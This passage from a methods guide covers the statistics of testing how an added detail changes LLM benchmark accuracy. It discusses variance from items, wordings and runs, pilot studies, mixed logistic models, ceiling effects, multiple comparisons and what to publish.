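The formula is approximate because it ignores that a wording may suit some items better than others. An exact version would include the variance this causes, divided by *I* × *W*, so extra runs wouldn't reduce it either. The formula also assumes that all items share the same few wordings, such as "a baker in Kenya" and "in Kenya, a baker". If the detail is phrased afresh for each item, the quirks of individual phrasings tend to cancel out over 200 items, but habits common to all of them, such as GPT-4o's style when it writes the paraphrases, don't.

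### What the result is meant to cover

The standard error depends on how widely the experimenter wants the result to apply. With 200 items, one wording and five runs, the standard error is 2.0 points for the effect on those items in that wording, because only variation between runs contributes. It rises to 2.5 points for similar items in the same wording, and to 3.9 points for similar items in other wordings.

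In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which needs a wider interval. Some of the 22 models they tested differed significantly from each other on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

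Treating every answer as an independent observation gives the wrong interval, whether the aim is to estimate performance on new questions or on the same ones. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. Pooling the 495 results for one model and prompt gave an interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99. A model usually passed or failed a problem on all five runs, so the later runs added little information about how it would do on other problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14%.

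In comparing two models on the same questions, Wang found repeats more useful than Zhou and colleagues did. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the gap between two typical models must be about 8 points to be significant with one answer per question, but only 2 to 4 points with many answers averaged. The two findings are compatible. Zhou and colleagues measured scores, which vary mostly because some problems are harder than others. In a comparison, much of that variation cancels out, so chance variation between runs makes up more of what remains.

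The effect of adding a detail is also a difference on the same items, so Wang's finding is the better guide to it. But that finding depends on the settings. On another programming benchmark, run-to-run noise was larger than variation between questions at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. Wang's comparisons also don't vary the wording, so we can't use them to estimate how much an extra wording would help.

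Repeats become more attractive when new items are expensive to write and check. For the precision of a score, Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of runs as

*R* = √[(run variance / item variance) × (cost of a new problem / cost of an answer)]

With their variance ratio of 0.28, repeats start to pay once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 answers.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance on reasoning tasks to repeats, but this component appears to capture only differences in overall score between runs. If so, most of the random variation in answers to single questions would be in the quarter of the variance that the paper leaves unexplained.

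### How much does wording contribute?

The assumed value of V<sub>wording</sub> matters a great deal, and few studies offer even an indirect estimate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) splits the uncertainty of an average score into its sources. One analysis used 200 MMLU questions, four prompt wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight runs. Differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance of the average, and differences in which questions suited which model accounted for another 10.5%. All terms involving wording together accounted for 2.7%, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings.

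A fifth wording didn't tell the models to answer with a letter. Many of the replies to it ran on until they were cut short, and Messing left it out because it changed the answer format. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion is reasonable, but the estimated effect of wording depends heavily on which wordings count as equivalent.

Messing also simulated different ways of using a budget on these questions. Asking each question three times in one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan based on a pilot study. The pilot-based plan added more questions first, and added new wordings only when all 200 questions were in use. A plan that added questions but never wordings stopped improving once all 200 were in use, and ended with about twice the error of the pilot-based plan.

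On AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which language models judge other models' replies, the choice of judge accounted for the largest share of the variance, 43.8%. Judges' disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions had almost no effect on average, but it affected some judges more than others, which added 12.4%. Using three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49% and require nine times as many judgments. Using three judges with five wordings and eight runs per wording would cut it by only a further 5% and require 120 times as many judgments as the original setup.

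More data can make a conclusion less reliable. In simulations with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, Messing replaced the voters with one judge model using one wording. With 2,000 matches, the 95% intervals contained the average result over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, less often than with 100 matches. The extra matches narrowed the intervals around the result for that one judge and wording, which differed from the average.

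Messing advises running a small pilot that varies everything likely to vary in practice, then spending the budget on the largest source of error. More items nearly always help, and no result should rest on one judge or one wording. This advice is sound, but the percentages can't be used in the formula above. They describe how much scores vary, and much of the 80% for MMLU comes from differences in question difficulty, which cancel out when the same questions are asked with and without a detail. They are also shares calculated after averaging over 200 questions but only four wordings.

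Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) provide a second estimate, though not for reasoning, in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and collecting 100 replies to each.

| Source of variance | Originality of ideas (%) | Number of ideas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4 | 4.2 |
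| Model | 40.9 | 51.3 |
| Repeated runs of one prompt on one model | 10.6 | 33.7 |

Most of the remainder comes from prompts that worked better for some models than for others. The share attributed to prompts overstates the effect of wording, because only four of the ten prompts were minor variations, such as a paraphrase or spelling errors. Others added an example, a creative persona or advice on how to think of ideas.

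Haase and colleagues warn against a version of Clark's fallacy, in which one reply is taken to represent everything a prompt might produce. Their 95% interval for the share of variation in originality that prompts explain, 35.8% to 37.1%, has a similar weakness, because they calculated it by resampling replies within each pairing of model and prompt. The interval therefore applies only to the ten prompts they used, and another ten could give a very different share.

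### Planning with a pilot

No one has published V<sub>wording</sub> for a new detail, so an experimenter has to estimate it. A pilot with 50 items, five wordings and two runs of each version requires 1,000 answers. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough to separate run variance from item variance. With a single run, as in *Brittlebench*, an experimenter can't separate variation between runs from variation between wordings.

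The second run matters because noise makes wordings look more different than they are. With the assumed values, 200 items and one run, the effects measured with different wordings would have a standard deviation of √(0.0009 + 0.42/200), or 5.5 points, although the true standard deviation is 3 points. Five wordings also give only a rough estimate of V<sub>wording</sub>. Even without run noise, a standard deviation of 3 points among five wordings is compatible with a true value from about 1.8 to 8.6 points.

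A power analysis then gives the size of the main experiment. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The design with five wordings and one run could therefore detect an effect of about 8 points, and the design with one wording and five runs an effect of about 11. To detect an effect of 5 points, 400 items in ten wordings (8,000 answers) would be enough. An effect of 3 points would take roughly 1,000 items in 20 wordings (40,000 answers).

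A one-point effect, about the size of many reported effects of names, would require more than 70 wordings even with unlimited items, unless it varied less between wordings than assumed here. Most experimenters studying such small effects will have to limit their conclusions to the wordings they tested.

### Choosing an analysis

A mixed logistic model can handle all these kinds of variation together. Let *P* be the chance that the model answers item *i* correctly in wording *w*, and let *D* be 1 if the detail is present and 0 if it isn't:

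log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*D* + *a*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>i</sub>*D* + *c*<sub>w</sub> + *d*<sub>w</sub>*D*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] | The log-odds of a correct answer, which can take any value while *P* stays between 0 and 1 |
| β<sub>0</sub> | The log-odds for a typical item in a typical wording, without the detail |
| β<sub>1</sub> | The typical effect of the detail, which the experiment is meant to estimate |
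| *a*<sub>i</sub> | How much easier or harder item *i* is than a typical item |
| *b*<sub>i</sub> | How much the detail's effect on item *i* differs from the typical effect |
| *c*<sub>w</sub> | How much easier or harder wording *w* makes the questions |
| *d*<sub>w</sub> | How much the detail's effect in wording *w* differs from the typical effect |

The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed effects (the two β terms) with random effects (the other four terms). It treats the random effects as draws from bell curves centered on zero and estimates each curve's width. The variances of *b*<sub>i</sub> and *d*<sub>w</sub> correspond to V<sub>item</sub> and V<sub>wording</sub>, but on the log-odds scale. Run-to-run noise has no separate term because the model already treats each answer as random, with probability *P* of being correct.

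Leaving out *b*<sub>i</sub> and *d*<sub>w</sub> amounts to assuming that the detail has the same effect on every item and in every wording, which can make the result look far too certain. (The model that Długosz and colleagues fitted to GSM-Symbolic had no *b*<sub>i</sub>, but they based their intervals on resampling whole templates, which allows for such differences.)

The same effect on the log-odds scale can also mean different changes in percentage points, depending on the starting accuracy. If β<sub>1</sub> is −0.34, the detail lowers accuracy from 50% to 42% on one item, from 80% to 74% on another and from 98% to 97% on a third. A report should therefore translate β<sub>1</sub> into percentage points for the items tested.

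Keller and colleagues found that mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages when the models' assumptions fit the data. However, the software sometimes fails to find a stable solution, and it can't estimate the spread across wordings well from only two or three. In that case, it is better to report the effect for each wording separately.

Simpler methods are often enough. With one wording and one run of each version, McNemar's test will do, though its conclusion applies only to that wording. With several answers per item, an experimenter can calculate the effect on each item and then the standard error from those *I* numbers:

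standard error = standard deviation of the item effects / √*I*

This is the simplest kind of clustered standard error, which treats all the answers to an item as one cluster. It accounts for differences between items and between runs, but not between wordings, because a wording that makes the detail more harmful shifts the effect on many items together. In the design with one wording and five runs, it would be about 2.5 points instead of 3.9.

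### When the questions are too easy

A test has a ceiling effect when it is so easy that many results reach the maximum, as Wang and Li (2025) explain in *Tobit Modeling for Dependent-Sample t-Tests and Moderated Regression*. Suppose a model solves 98% of 200 items. A helpful detail can then correct at most four answers. Even if it corrected all four and caused no new errors, the mid-p value would be about 6%, so no improvement could be significant. Harmful details are easier to detect, but on items that the model finds very easy, they may lower accuracy so little that they look harmless.

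Researchers can also disagree about a ceiling after an experiment. *Robustness of Statistical Methods When Measure Is Affected by Ceiling and/or Floor Effect* describes one such dispute in psychology. One study found that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after reading words about cleanliness, but a replication found no difference. A critic argued that so many people in the replication gave the highest rating that no difference could appear, while others who analyzed the same data disagreed. An experimenter can avoid this dispute by setting a maximum accuracy for the bare items beforehand.

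Harder items solve the problem, but the selection method can create a false effect. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each item, and the experimenter keeps only those it answered correctly in the bare version. Accuracy on the bare version is then 100% by construction, but a second run of the same questions would score about 70%. Added detail that has no effect would therefore seem to lower accuracy by about 30 points. The experimenter can avoid this by using one set of runs to choose the items and then running both versions again.

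### Choosing wordings and tests in advance

An experimenter who tries several wordings and reports the most striking one can also find an effect where none exists. With the assumed values and no average effect, the largest drop among five wordings, each run once on 200 items, would average about 6.4 points. Leaving out a wording because it "didn't work" has a similar result.

The wordings should therefore be final before testing begins. Several people can write them independently, and readers who haven't seen any results can reject those that change the meaning. Sometimes a prompt needs adjusting first, for example because the model's answers don't follow the required format. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends making such adjustments on separate questions and calls failure to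 do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in trying to bring out a model's abilities.

Testing more effects also raises the chance of a false alarm. A factorial design with three details has seven effects to test. If none is real and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95<sup>7</sup>, or 30%. Suppose the seven p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80. Four are below 0.05, but the Holm–Bonferroni correction raises the two smallest to 0.028 and 0.072, so only one effect remains significant.

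The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects, rather than the chance of any false alarm. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/7, the next with 0.05 × 2/7 and so on, and here it keeps two effects. It suits a search for details worth testing again, while Holm–Bonferroni is better for a final claim. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids most of the multiple-comparisons problem.

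Stopping early can also produce false alarms. If an experimenter checks the results after every 50 items and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5%, the false alarm rate will be well above 5%. Preregistration, or recording the plan before collecting any data, makes such choices visible. The plan should state the items, wordings, number of runs, main test and reasons for excluding an answer.

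### What to publish

Readers need the exact text of every prompt version, including the instructions and any worked examples. They also need the answer and mark for every run, because an average can't show which items changed. The International Network recommends keeping full logs, along with the model version, the company that served it, the settings and the code version. It also advises checking a sample of automatic marks against human judgments.

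Experimenters should report the accuracy of each version, the gains and losses, the effect in each wording, and every comparison they made, significant or not. They should also state which kinds of variation an interval covers, because it is hard to interpret otherwise. For the baker's question and 199 others, an adequate summary might read: "Across 200 items in five wordings, with one run of each version, adding a distractor with a number lowered accuracy by 6.0 points (95% interval 0.5 to 11.5, allowing for variation among items, wordings and runs). The loss ranged from 1 to 12 points depending on the wording."
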